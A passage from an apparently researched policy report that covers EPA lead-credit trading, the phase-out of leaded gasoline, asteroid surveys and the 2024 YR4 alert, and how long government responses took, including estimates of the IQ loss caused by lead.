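| Leaded gasoline (gallons) | 100 million | 100 million | 200 million |
| Lead used (grams) | 80 million | 140 million | 220 million |
| Credits received (grams) | 110 million | 110 million | 220 million |
| Credits traded (grams) | sells 30 million | buys 30 million | 0 |

Without trading, the second refinery would be breaking the law. With it, both comply, and the average over their 200 million gallons is exactly 1.1 grams. Each refinery reported its trades to the EPA every quarter, and the agency checked that

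(lead used + credits sold − credits bought) / leaded gallons ≤ 1.1

This is (80 + 30) / 100 for the first refinery and (140 − 30) / 100 for the second, or 1.1 for both. The EPA did not collect prices, but credits seem to have cost less than a cent per gram in the early years. At that price the second refinery would pay at most $300,000, or 0.3 cents per gallon sold.

The program set no limit on total lead, so it was not cap-and-trade like the later sulfur dioxide program. If the second refinery made another 10 million leaded gallons, it would receive credits for another 11 million grams. Kerr and Maré point out that this rewarded refiners for making too much leaded gasoline. However, they saw no sign of overproduction in the national figures, because drivers were switching to unleaded gasoline so quickly.

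Refiners traded lead credits heavily. In 1983 and 1984 they made between 167 and 345 trades every quarter, and by the second quarter of 1987 more than half of all the lead they used had been traded as credits. But in Kerr and Maré's sample of 87 refineries, about two thirds of the credits bought came from other refineries in the same company. Prices were commercially sensitive, and buyers worried that credits from unfamiliar sellers might be invalid. Small independent refineries, which had the most to gain from buying credits, were more likely to stay out. Kerr and Maré estimate that such obstacles prevented 10 to 20 percent of the possible gains from trade.

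Trading also affected which refineries bought new equipment. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 and recorded when each one installed isomerization, a process that raises octane by rearranging gasoline molecules. Tighter lead limits led more refineries to install it. Trading made refineries with low costs more likely to install it, relative to those with high costs, than they were when each refinery had to meet the limit by itself. Economists would expect this if refiners were looking for the cheapest way to cut lead overall.

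### The 1985 cost-benefit study

Lead use fell more slowly than the EPA had forecast. In 1982 the agency predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams in 1988. By 1985 it expected 35.7 billion, 67 percent more, according to a press release from EPA (1985).

The main reason was that many people were putting leaded gasoline in cars designed for unleaded. A 1983 EPA survey found that 15.5 percent of these cars had been misfueled, and the true share was probably higher, since owners could refuse to have their cars tested. Leaded gasoline cost about seven cents a gallon less at the pump, although it was less than two cents cheaper to make. The lead ruined the catalytic converters, which in recent models raised emissions of unburned fuel by 500 percent and of carbon monoxide by 300 percent.

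The EPA considered inspecting cars more widely, but estimated that this would cost about $650 million a year and still miss many offenders. Inspections also wouldn't have reduced the lead from older cars that could legally use leaded gasoline. The agency decided instead to remove nearly all the lead from gasoline, and its economists calculated what this would cost.

They used a model of the US refining industry that the Department of Energy had developed, with about 350 equations. Given the demand for each fuel and a limit on lead, the model found the cheapest way for refineries to meet both. Schwartz and colleagues ran it once with the existing limit of 1.1 grams and once with a limit of 0.1. The difference in cost was $608 million for 1986. They then estimated the benefits for the same year, in 1983 dollars:

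| | 1986 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Children's health and schooling | $600 |
| Car maintenance | $914 |
| Fuel economy | $187 |
| Less pollution from damaged converters | $222 |
| **Benefits without blood pressure** | **$1,924** |
| Adult blood pressure | $5,897 |
| **All benefits** | **$7,821** |
| Refining cost | $608 |

The $600 million estimate for children is deliberately low. The rule would keep about 171,000 children below 25 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, the CDC's new threshold for follow-up. For each of them, the economists counted $900 of medical care and $2,600 of extra teaching, or $3,500 in total. They left out damage that treatment and teaching could not repair, and any benefit to children who were already below 25 micrograms.

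Car owners would save on maintenance because lead and the chemicals added with it corrode exhaust systems and foul spark plugs. The saving was only about $17 a year for a car driven 10,000 miles, but across all the affected cars it exceeded the cost of the rule. Leaded gasoline therefore cost the country more than it saved, even apart from its effects on health. Individual drivers could still save money by buying it, because the price difference at the pump, seven cents a gallon, was much larger than the difference in manufacturing cost. A car that got 15 miles to the gallon would use about 670 gallons in 10,000 miles, so its owner would save about $47 on gasoline and pay about $17 more for maintenance.

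Three quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure, the most disputed item. Two studies based on the national survey had just found that men with more lead in their blood had higher blood pressure, with no apparent threshold. From this the economists predicted that the rule would prevent 5,134 deaths in 1986, which they valued at $1 million each. This estimate covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data on heart disease came from studies with few other participants. The rest of the blood pressure benefits came from fewer heart attacks, strokes and cases of high blood pressure.

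The EPA said that it did not rely on these blood pressure results in setting the limit, because other scientists had not had time to review them. It didn't need them, because the benefits were more than three times the cost without the effects on blood pressure, and almost 13 times the cost with them. Even if the savings to car owners are also left out, the benefits to children and from cleaner exhaust come to $822 million, which is more than the $608 million cost.

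On March 4, 1985, the EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, effective July 1, and to 0.1 grams, effective January 1, 1986. It allowed the remaining 0.1 grams because some older engines might need a little lead to protect their valves. That need was doubtful, since the US Army had switched many kinds of vehicles to unleaded gasoline in the 1970s without detecting any increase in valve problems.

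### Banking and false credits

Three weeks later, as the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported, the EPA gave refiners more flexibility in meeting the new limits. A refinery that used less lead than the law allowed in 1985 could bank the difference for use in 1986 or 1987. For example, a refinery that made 5 million gallons with 0.9 grams of lead per gallon when the limit was 1.1 could bank a million grams. A year later, it could use that lead to make 10 million gallons at 0.2 grams per gallon instead of 0.1.

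The EPA expected refiners to bank between 7.0 and 9.1 billion grams, which would save them up to $226 million, but they banked 10.6 billion. As with sulfur dioxide, banking brought some of the reduction forward, because refiners cut lead ahead of schedule in 1985 and then exceeded the stricter limits for the next two years. The EPA ended trading and the use of banked credits after 1987, so every refinery then had to meet the 0.1 gram limit itself.

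Credits were also easy to abuse. The EPA had planned to monitor about 250 refineries, but under its rules anyone who blended gasoline counted as a refinery. Service stations found they could earn credits by adding alcohol to leaded gasoline. If a station mixed 1,000 gallons of alcohol into 9,000 gallons of gasoline with 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, it had 10,000 gallons containing 9,900 grams of lead. The limit allowed 11,000 grams, so the station could sell credits for the remaining 1,100 grams. By the beginning of 1985 about 300 of these blenders were reporting trades, and within a year there were about 600.

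Adding alcohol did lower the lead in each gallon, so the blenders were not necessarily cheating, and Newell and Rogers think it was probably a cheap way to reduce lead. But the blenders' paperwork overwhelmed the EPA's computer system. In a random sample of 374 reports in 1986, government auditors found errors in 49 percent of those from blenders and 36 percent of those from refiners. While officials processed reports by hand, people could sell and resell invalid credits, and some sellers went out of business before anyone noticed.

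Some violations were deliberate, such as claiming credits for gasoline that nobody had made. The EPA had expected most violations to come from a few large refiners, but they came from many small ones. Up to 1986 it issued 71 notices of violation, proposing penalties of $17.8 million. After it began auditing refineries, it issued 17 notices in 1987 alone, proposing penalties of more than $54 million. Newell and Rogers suggest that the agency could have avoided much of this trouble by limiting who could trade or fixing the number of credits in advance, as Congress later did for sulfur dioxide.

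### How much the limits achieved

By 1981 the limits on refineries and the replacement of old cars had together cut lead to a level that replacing cars alone would not have reached until about 1987. Newell and Rogers cite an internal EPA estimate that the limits accounted for 36 percent of the reduction between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons of lead. The other 64 percent came from drivers replacing old cars with new ones that used unleaded gasoline.

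The 64 percent was also a result of regulation, since new cars needed unleaded gasoline because of the Clean Air Act and filling stations sold it because of the EPA's converter rule. The estimate shows that Americans got more of the benefit from rules written to protect converters than from rules written to protect health.

The EPA studied a complete ban in 1985. It estimated that going from 0.1 grams to zero in 1988 would cost refiners $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million, including about 400 fewer deaths from heart disease. It still delayed the ban because of the older engines. By the time the federal ban on lead in gasoline for motor vehicles took effect in January 1996, almost all of the lead had already been removed.

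The lead program gave regulators confidence that trading could work, and officials used it as a model for other programs. Gorman and Solomon see its influence in the sulfur dioxide market and in the Montreal Protocol, which let companies trade production rights.

### The rest of the world

Companies kept selling lead additives abroad despite American limits. Ethyl's overseas business grew tenfold between 1964 and 1981, according to The Nation. UN News' *End of leaded fuel use a 'milestone for multilateralism'* reports that most rich countries had banned leaded gasoline by the 1980s. The BBC dates these bans from the 1980s onward, which fits the American ban in 1996 better.

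Poorer countries generally took longer, partly because leaded gasoline was cheaper to make. Mexico was among the earlier ones to phase it out. *Children's Blood Lead Concentrations from 1988 to 2015 in Mexico City* reports that Mexico introduced gasoline with less lead in 1990, lowered the permitted amount of tetraethyl lead in 1991, 1992 and 1994, and eliminated it in 1997. But UN News reports that almost all low- and middle-income countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002.

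That year the UN Environment Programme began hosting the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, which campaigned to eliminate leaded gasoline. UNEP (2021) lists governments, the oil industry and civil society groups among its members. Ipieca, the oil industry's environmental association, says in *The global end of leaded petrol* (2021) that it helped found the partnership. Rob de Jong, who led the UN's work on transport, told the BBC that the campaign invested heavily in public awareness and in showing what lead does to children.

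Most countries then phased out lead quickly. Most of the Middle East and the former Soviet Union had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2003, most of Africa by 2006, and most of Asia and the Pacific by 2007, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. By this time refiners had decades of experience making gasoline without lead, and the oil industry was helping the campaign instead of fighting it.

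A few countries took much longer. Atieno names Afghanistan, Algeria, Iraq, Myanmar, North Korea and Yemen. Algeria was the last to stop. In June 2021 its energy ministry announced the end of leaded gasoline but planned to let the national oil company keep selling it until December. Filling stations ran out of it in July.

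## How asteroid surveys reduce the risk of impact, and what remains undone

Asteroids have hurt very few people in recorded history, whereas acid rain and leaded gasoline had been doing harm for decades before governments acted. In the largest impact of modern times, an asteroid exploded over a remote part of Siberia in 1908 and flattened trees as far as 22 miles away, according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). Astronomers who wanted a systematic search had to argue mainly from evidence about the distant past.

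### From the dinosaurs to a search program

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported unusually large amounts of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in Earth's crust and much more common in asteroids. The team proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometers across had struck Earth and thrown up enough dust to darken the sky, killing plants and starving the animals that depended on them. In 1991 geologists identified a crater of the right age, more than 160 kilometers wide, beneath the Yucatán Peninsula in Mexico.

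Impacts that large happen tens of millions of years apart, so the hypothesis gave little reason to hurry. But smaller asteroids are far more common, and one only a kilometer across could still cause a global catastrophe. In the early 1990s Congress asked NASA how to find such objects faster. NASA proposed an international network called the Spaceguard Survey, a name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, but nobody built it. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a history by the NASA officials Landis, Johnson and Fast, reports that the 1992 plan called for six telescopes with mirrors 2.5 meters wide. They would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 to $15 million a year to run.

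In July 1994, astronomers around the world watched the pieces of a broken comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as big as Earth. The collision was close to a warning shot, except that it harmed nobody. Landis and colleagues credit it with much of the impetus for NASA's search program, which began in 1998. Congress directed NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometer across within ten years. The program couldn't afford new telescopes, so it refitted old ones that few astronomers were using. It reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

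The search was very cheap. Its budget was about $4 million in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, according to a 2014 audit by NASA's inspector general. The same office's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports a budget of $41 million in 2025. If $4 million was typical of the early years, finding the large asteroids cost about $50 million in total, roughly the price of the Spaceguard telescopes alone.

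No industry stood to lose money from the search, as coal companies and Ethyl did from pollution rules. The search also has public support, with 60 percent of Americans saying in a 2023 Pew survey that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. And the United States did not have to wait for other countries, since NASA-funded surveys have made more than 98 percent of all discoveries. The main political obstacle was that the search never seemed urgent enough to compete with NASA's other projects.

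### How a survey finds an asteroid

A survey telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in one night. Pan-STARRS, a pair of telescopes in Hawaii, typically takes four 45-second exposures 20 minutes apart. An asteroid moves a little against the background stars between exposures, and software looks for that movement.

The observers send the positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts. Its director told a House hearing that the center handles more than 50 million observations a year from 2,600 observatories in 80 countries, according to *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). The center posts possible new objects on a public web page, where other astronomers, including amateurs, can see which ones need confirming.

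Astronomers next calculate the orbit by looking for the ellipse around the Sun that best fits all the observations, as NASA JPL's *Asteroid Watch* explains. One night's positions cover only a tiny arc, so many ellipses fit almost equally well. These ellipses place the asteroid in nearly the same spot next week, but the positions they give for ten years from now may be millions of kilometers apart. Later observations rule out most of these orbits, as do older images in which nobody had noticed the asteroid.

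Computers then follow the orbits that are still possible up to a century ahead and work out how likely it is that the true one leads to Earth. A simplified version shows why this probability can rise before it falls. Suppose that on a certain date the asteroid could be anywhere along a line of length L, with every point equally likely, and that Earth, which has a diameter d of about 12,700 kilometers, is somewhere on that line. Then

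chance of impact = d / L

If the line of the asteroid's possible positions is 1.27 million kilometers long, the chance of impact is 1 percent. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometers and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. If the next observations shorten it again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero, even though the asteroid's path has stayed the same throughout.

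The Torino scale, which astronomers have used since 1999, combines the probability and energy of a possible impact into a single number from 0 to 10. Level 0 means no meaningful danger. Two or three times a year, an asteroid reaches level 1, and it usually drops back to 0 after a few more observations. Level 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could destroy a small area, and level 4 means the same chance of devastation across a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen.

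Only one asteroid, Apophis, has ever reached level 4 on the Torino impact hazard scale. In late 2004, the chance that it would hit Earth in 2029 rose to 2.7 percent. Within days, astronomers found it in archived images from three months before its discovery, which ruled out the collision (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Apophis will pass within about 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029, close enough to see without a telescope.

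### What discovery does to the risk

Finding an asteroid doesn't move it, but it does change how much danger remains as far as anyone can tell. Let λ be the number of impacts in an average year, D the deaths an impact would cause, and c the survey completeness, which is the share of such asteroids that astronomers have found and tracked. If they have calculated that none of these will hit, then

remaining risk = λ × D × (1 − c)

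Suppose an asteroid more than a kilometer across hits Earth once every 500,000 years and kills a billion people. Before the search, the expected toll is 1,000,000,000 / 500,000, or 2,000 deaths a year. This is a long-run average, and the actual toll in nearly every year is zero. Once astronomers have found 90 percent of these asteroids and ruled out an impact by any of them, the expected toll falls to 200 deaths a year.

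It would be a mistake to say that the survey saves the other 1,800 people. If the asteroids it found were all going to miss, they would have killed nobody anyway, and astronomers have only learned that the danger was smaller than it might have been. A survey saves lives when it finds an asteroid that is going to hit and people can then deflect it or get out of the way. Let q be the share of deaths that people could prevent after a warning. Before the search begins, the number of deaths it can be expected to prevent each year is

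λ × D × c × q

If q is one half, this is 900. If q is zero, it is zero, because people would know the date of the disaster but could do nothing about it. The remaining risk would still fall to 200 if every asteroid in the catalog turned out to be harmless. That knowledge has some value of its own, since nobody has to build defenses against an asteroid that will miss.

Published estimates are similar to the illustrative figures. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the average chance of an asteroid 1 to 10 kilometers across hitting Earth at 1 in 6,000 per century, or about one every 600,000 years. Astronomers have found about 95 percent of asteroids this size, so he puts the chance for the next hundred years at 1 in 120,000. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), published when the search for the largest asteroids was nearly complete, estimated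 that asteroids of all sizes would kill an average of 91 people a year.

These calculations are possible because an asteroid's path, unlike a volcanic eruption, can be predicted decades ahead. The calculations are less reliable for comets from the outer solar system, which may appear only months before they arrive.

Astronomers also have to estimate c without knowing how many asteroids they have missed. One method is to check how often a survey detects asteroids that are already in the catalog. If it detects 100 large asteroids and 90 are already cataloged, then astronomers have probably found about 90 percent of the total. This method overstates the share if the missing asteroids are harder to see than the known ones, which is likely, since some are very dark and some spend most of their time in the glare of the Sun.

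### The missed goal for smaller asteroids

In 2005 Congress gave NASA the harder goal of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region but not the whole world. NASA had found about 24 percent of them by September 2014 and 45 percent by April 2025. At that pace, about two percentage points a year, it would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s. NASA has said that reaching the goal would take at least 30 years with existing telescopes, because the remaining asteroids are harder to find.

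Bruce Betts of the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, told ABC News that the main reason for the failure was a lack of sufficiently sensitive telescopes. He was right, but NASA had known for years what kind of telescope it needed. Scientists had proposed an infrared space telescope, then called NEOCam, and in 2015 it entered a NASA competition for planetary science missions. NASA did not select it. A telescope designed mainly to protect people is at a disadvantage in a contest for the best science, and no other part of NASA's budget was large enough to pay for it. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money. NASA committed to building the telescope, now called NEO Surveyor, in November 2022, 17 years after the law and two years after its deadline.

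Tight budgets had already forced NASA to slow the project. The NASA Office of Inspector General reports that this raised the project's estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028. The new estimate would cover the whole ground-based search for 39 years at its 2025 budget.

NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids by their heat. Sunlight warms a dark asteroid at least as much as a bright one, so the telescope will find objects that reflect too little light for ordinary surveys. It will also give better estimates of their size, because a small, shiny asteroid can look like a large, dark one in visible light. The telescope will sit between Earth and the Sun, about a million miles from Earth, and will search parts of the sky much closer to the Sun than observers on the ground can.

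In July 2019 astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 meters wide on the same day it passed Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit. In June 2020 another, between 50 and 200 meters wide, came inside the Moon's orbit, and nobody saw it until it had gone by. According to the inspector general's report, an impact by the second asteroid could have leveled buildings more than 12 miles away.

The project has gone fairly well since 2022. NASA promised to launch by June 2028, and NASA JPL's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* gives a launch date no earlier than September 2027. Engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft in May 2026, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026), and in October NASA (2026) reported that the sunshade, its largest component, was ready. The telescope should find two thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids over 140 meters within five years and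 90 percent within 10 to 12. If it launches in 2027, NASA will reach the 2005 goal between 2037 and 2039, 17 to 19 years late.

In May 2025, NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office had only one full-time civil servant overseeing the asteroid search, with help from a contractor. The inspector general had criticized a similar arrangement in 2014, when a single official ran the program. Two observatories also told auditors that they had put off maintenance for lack of money, and one of them needed to replace two old cameras. The small staff did not cause NASA to miss the 2020 deadline, since more managers could not have made the telescopes more sensitive, but it could become a serious problem when discoveries speed up.

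The catalog of near-Earth objects has grown from about 12,000 in 2014 to more than 40,000, a milestone reported in *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth* (Todd, 2026). NEO Surveyor and the new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile may together find ten times as many objects as current surveys do. Telescopes on the ground will have to make many of the follow-up observations needed to keep track of them all. China is planning its own warning system, including spacecraft to look for asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*).

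### The alert over asteroid 2024 YR4

Even if NASA had met the 2005 goal in full, it might not have found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters across, which is too small to count toward the goal but big enough to wreck a city. Astronomers have found about 16,000 near-Earth asteroids of roughly this size and think another 215,000 are undiscovered, according to Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*. That makes the survey of asteroids this size about 7 percent complete.

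A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It had come from the daytime sky, where ground-based telescopes can't observe, so nobody would have known beforehand if it had been on course to hit Earth that Christmas. Astronomers then found a small chance that it would hit on December 22, 2032, after two more orbits of the Sun.

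Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review he wrote for NASA after interviewing 36 experts, traces how the estimate changed:

| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | about 0.05% | Discovery |
| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | New data from a large telescope in Chile |
| January 29 | 1.3% | First formal international warning about an asteroid |
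| February 18 | 3.1% | Peak |
| February 24 | 0.004% | End of the alert |

The asteroid reached level 1 on the Torino scale within days and level 3 on January 27, when the chance of impact passed 1 percent. Above 1 percent, NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other agencies, and the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, must notify the United Nations. Three centers, one in California and two in Italy, calculated the odds independently to check one another's results. When wildfires closed the California center in January, one of its scientists, Davide Farnocchia, continued the work from his home in Idaho.

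Astronomers expected the estimated probability of impact to rise. In mid-January Farnocchia estimated a 70 percent chance that it would go above 1 percent as more observations came in. Astronomers also expected it to fall sharply after that, though they couldn't be sure. If an estimate of 3 percent is accurate, about 3 of every 100 asteroids that reach it will hit Earth and the rest will miss.

The asteroid was hard to observe because it was moving away and fading. By late January, only telescopes with mirrors about 2 meters wide or larger could add useful observations. Bright moonlight then stopped observations for about a week in February, and when they resumed, the asteroid was about six times fainter. Micheli and colleagues credit the largest telescopes in the world, including the Very Large Telescope in Chile and Keck in Hawaii, with the observations that ruled out an impact. IAWN's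 *Final Notification* (2025) closed the alert 59 days after discovery.

Radar might have settled much sooner whether 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, because it measures an asteroid's distance directly. The only working radar that could have done this, at Goldstone in California, would have had to observe the asteroid by December 29, before anyone realized it was important. According to the radar astronomer Lance Benner, observations from the more powerful radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico would probably have taken 2024 YR4 off the list of risks early on. The Arecibo telescope collapsed in December 2020 after its cables failed.

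Earlier observations had left a chance of about 4 percent that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) describe photographing it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, when it was far too faint for any telescope on the ground. The images reduced the uncertainty in its 2032 position from 23,000 kilometers to 720. It will miss the center of the Moon by about 22,900 kilometers, and it will not hit Earth in the next hundred years. NASA pointed out that the orbit had not changed and that astronomers now knew it more precisely.

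de Wit and colleagues expect more cases like this one. New surveys will find many small asteroids that fade within weeks, before anyone can calculate their orbits well, and few telescopes can follow them after that. More discoveries could therefore mean more alerts that stay open for years.

### Whether anyone could have deflected it

If the odds had gone the other way, governments would have had less than eight years to respond. Crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid is the only deflection method that anyone has tested on a real one. In September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 meters across that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit of nearly 12 hours by about half an hour. The test posed no danger to Earth, and it showed that a spacecraft could find and hit such a small target on its own.

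The push from a collision is tiny. If a spacecraft of mass m hits an asteroid of mass M at speed v from directly behind or in front, the asteroid's speed changes by

Δv = β × m × v / M

where β is greater than 1 if the impact throws debris backward, which adds to the push. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) uses a β of 3, in line with the results from DART, and a mass of 290 million kilograms. A spacecraft of 500 kilograms at 6 kilometers per second, slightly lighter and slower than DART, would then change the asteroid's speed by about 3 centimeters per second.

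That can be enough if it happens early. A change in speed, Δv, also changes how long the asteroid takes to go around the Sun, so it arrives a little earlier or later on every lap. After a time t, the shift along its path is roughly 3 × Δv × t. To move 2024 YR4 by the radius of Earth, 6,400 kilometers, the spacecraft would have to hit it a little over two years before the impact date. But in early 2025 astronomers knew only that the asteroid was between 40 and 90 meters wide. At 90 meters it would have been more than three times as heavy as at 60, and the same spacecraft would have needed over seven years. Results were similar in computer simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one spacecraft like DART could safely deflect a 90-meter asteroid in about ten years.

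No space agency had such a spacecraft waiting. Engineers considered diverting one of several probes already on their way to other asteroids, at least for a closer look, but none could easily reach 2024 YR4. Patrick Michel, who leads a European mission to study the asteroid that DART hit, told Scientific American that stopping 2024 YR4 was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. He added that experts didn't really tell the public this at the time, because they were fairly sure the risk would go away.

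The asteroid met the official criteria for planning a deflection mission. At its meeting on February 5, 2025, the space agencies' advisory group decided it was too early to recommend one and agreed to look again in April or May. This was sensible, since the delay would be three months at most and the extra observations were likely to settle the question. The decision would have been harder in May if the odds of impact had still been a few percent. The asteroid would have been out of sight until 2028, and governments would have had to choose between waiting and spending a great deal of money on a spacecraft they would probably never need.

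*2024 YR4* (2026), a study of old images that might show the asteroid, calls 2028 too late to begin preparing a mission to redirect it. The *Preliminary Analysis* found that a spacecraft of tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched in late 2027 or during most of 2028, could shift the asteroid by 1,000 kilometers before 2032. These results are compatible because engineers would have to start building the spacecraft years before a 2028 launch, and a shift of 1,000 kilometers would have prevented only a glancing blow.

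A nuclear explosion would work faster. Livermore researchers calculate that a one-megaton bomb could vaporize an asteroid 100 meters across, and experts discussed this option for 2024 YR4. But using a nuclear bomb this way would violate international law, and other countries might object to the launch of a nuclear weapon on a large rocket. In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro objected more generally that any technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it. They thought such misuse might be more likely than a natural impact. This is a reasonable argument against keeping powerful deflection systems ready when no asteroid is known to be a threat. It is less convincing against small spacecraft like DART, which can barely move an asteroid, and it does not apply to searching for asteroids.

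For an object as small as 2024 YR4, governments could also evacuate the area and let it hit. That requires no spacecraft, but people would need to know where it would land, and their government would need to be able to move them in time. In February 2025, the strip of possible impact points ran across central Africa and South Asia and included Lagos and Mumbai, which each have more than ten million people.

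## How long the responses took and what the delay cost

NASA proposed a search for large asteroids in 1992 and began one six years later. The US government took eight times as long to limit lead in gasoline after Yandell Henderson's public warning. The lags in this table run from the first well-grounded warning to the first binding rule or funded program that addressed the danger:

| | First well-grounded warning | First binding rule or funded program | Lag | Target met |
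|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain (US) | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | 2007 |
| Leaded gasoline (US) | 1925 | 1973 | 48 years | 1996 |
| Asteroids over 1 kilometer | 1992 | 1998 | 6 years | 2010 |

Power plants got below the sulfur dioxide cap three years before the legal deadline, according to EPA (2015). The table leaves out NASA's harder target, for asteroids at least 140 meters across, because NASA will not reach it before 2037.

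People could argue for other starting dates. Counting from the 1980 paper on the dinosaurs would make the asteroid lag 18 years, but that paper made a claim about the distant past, and nobody had yet worked out what to do about the asteroids still in orbit. For acid rain, 1974 is the year *Science* published Likens and Bormann's article, which the Cary Institute's *50 years after its discovery, acid rain has lessons for climate change* credits with starting an environmental movement.

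Scientists had understood much of the problem long before that. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019) write in *Acid rain and air pollution* that the English chemist Robert Angus Smith coined the term "acid rain" in a nineteenth-century book that almost every later researcher ignored. Eville Gorham worked out many of the causes and effects between 1955 and 1963, but met what he called a "thundering silence". In October 1967, Svante Odén turned such findings into a public warning with a deliberately provocative article in a Swedish newspaper. European countries signed their first treaty to cut sulfur emissions in 1985, 18 years after Odén's article, a lag about as long as the American one. Some Eastern European governments signed the treaty but cut emissions very little until communism and much of their heavy industry collapsed around 1990.

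### When to start the clock for lead

The choice of date matters far more for leaded gasoline. William Mansfield Clark's 1922 warning went to a government agency, not the public, so the earliest candidate is Henderson's 1925 speech. In its health rule, EPA (1973) announced limits that would fall from 1.7 grams of lead per gallon in July 1975 to 0.6 in July 1978, but enforcement began only in 1979.

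| Start of the clock | Lag to the 1973 rule | Lag to enforcement in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| 1925, Henderson's speech | 48 years | 54 years |
| 1965, Patterson's paper | 8 years | 14 years |
| 1979, Needleman's study of children | −6 years | 0 years |

The delay over leaded gasoline can reasonably be counted from 1965, when Clair Patterson published measurements showing that ordinary people carried unnatural amounts of lead. No independent scientist had shown this before, and in 1926 a committee of medical experts had found no good grounds for a ban. By this count, the government took eight years to respond, not much longer than it took with asteroids.

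But a warning needs good reasons, not proof. Henderson knew that lead was a poison that builds up in the body, and he correctly predicted how exposure would spread. Patterson did not have proof of harm either. If we measured the delay from when there was strong evidence that typical levels of lead made children ill, it would start in 1979, six years after the EPA responded. The evidence was also missing because the government had left nearly all the research to industry, so starting in 1965 would credit the government with a shorter delay because it had failed to investigate.

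So 1925 is the defensible start of the delay. The later date is still useful because it splits the delay into 40 years to get independent evidence and 8 years to write a rule.

Other countries' experience with lead paint suggests that such a long delay was avoidable. Needleman and Gee recount that by 1925 there was plenty of evidence that children were getting lead poisoning from household paint. Many European countries and Australia banned lead paint between 1909 and the 1930s, but the United States did not ban it for interior surfaces until 1971. The early bans were meant to protect painters, and children benefited by accident, much as American children later benefited from rules written for catalytic converters.

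### What lead did to Americans' IQ

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 points per person.

They began with blood tests of 11,616 young children in the national health surveys from 1976 to 2016, and sorted the children into seven categories of blood lead. No nationally representative tests exist from before 1976. To fill the gap, they measured how closely the share of children in each category had followed the country's use of leaded gasoline from 1976 to 1993. They then used gasoline records to estimate blood lead back to 1940. An earlier study that pooled data from several countries supplied the IQ loss at each level. The last step was a sum over the seven categories:

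total loss = Σ Nₖ × ℓₖ

Here Nₖ is the number of people in category k and ℓₖ is the IQ loss at the middle of that category. For example, the 20.8 million people born from 1966 to 1970 lost an average of 5.9 IQ points, or about 123 million points in total.

The losses were very uneven. People born from 1961 to 1975 were a fifth of the population in 2015 but had suffered about 42 percent of the loss. Those born in the decade after Patterson's paper account for about 239 million of the points lost, so even the last years of the delay did substantial harm. Exposure also differed by race. In the late 1970s, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, compared with 14.9 for white children.

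A loss of 2.6 IQ points would be hard to notice in one person. But about 7 percent of those born from 1966 to 1975 had more than 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood as children, and they lost 7.4 points on average. A loss that large is enough to move some people who were already well below average into the range of intellectual disability. Earlier studies, which assumed smaller IQ losses, estimated that the US economy lost $165 billion to $319 billion in wages.

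The estimate is weakest for 1940 to 1975, because McFarland and colleagues had to assume that gasoline lead and blood lead were related in the same way then as they were later. The very close relationship they found is weaker evidence than it seems, because both fell steadily from 1976 to 1993, and any two things that fall together will appear closely related. Better support comes from other countries, where blood lead rose and fell with leaded gasoline at different times.

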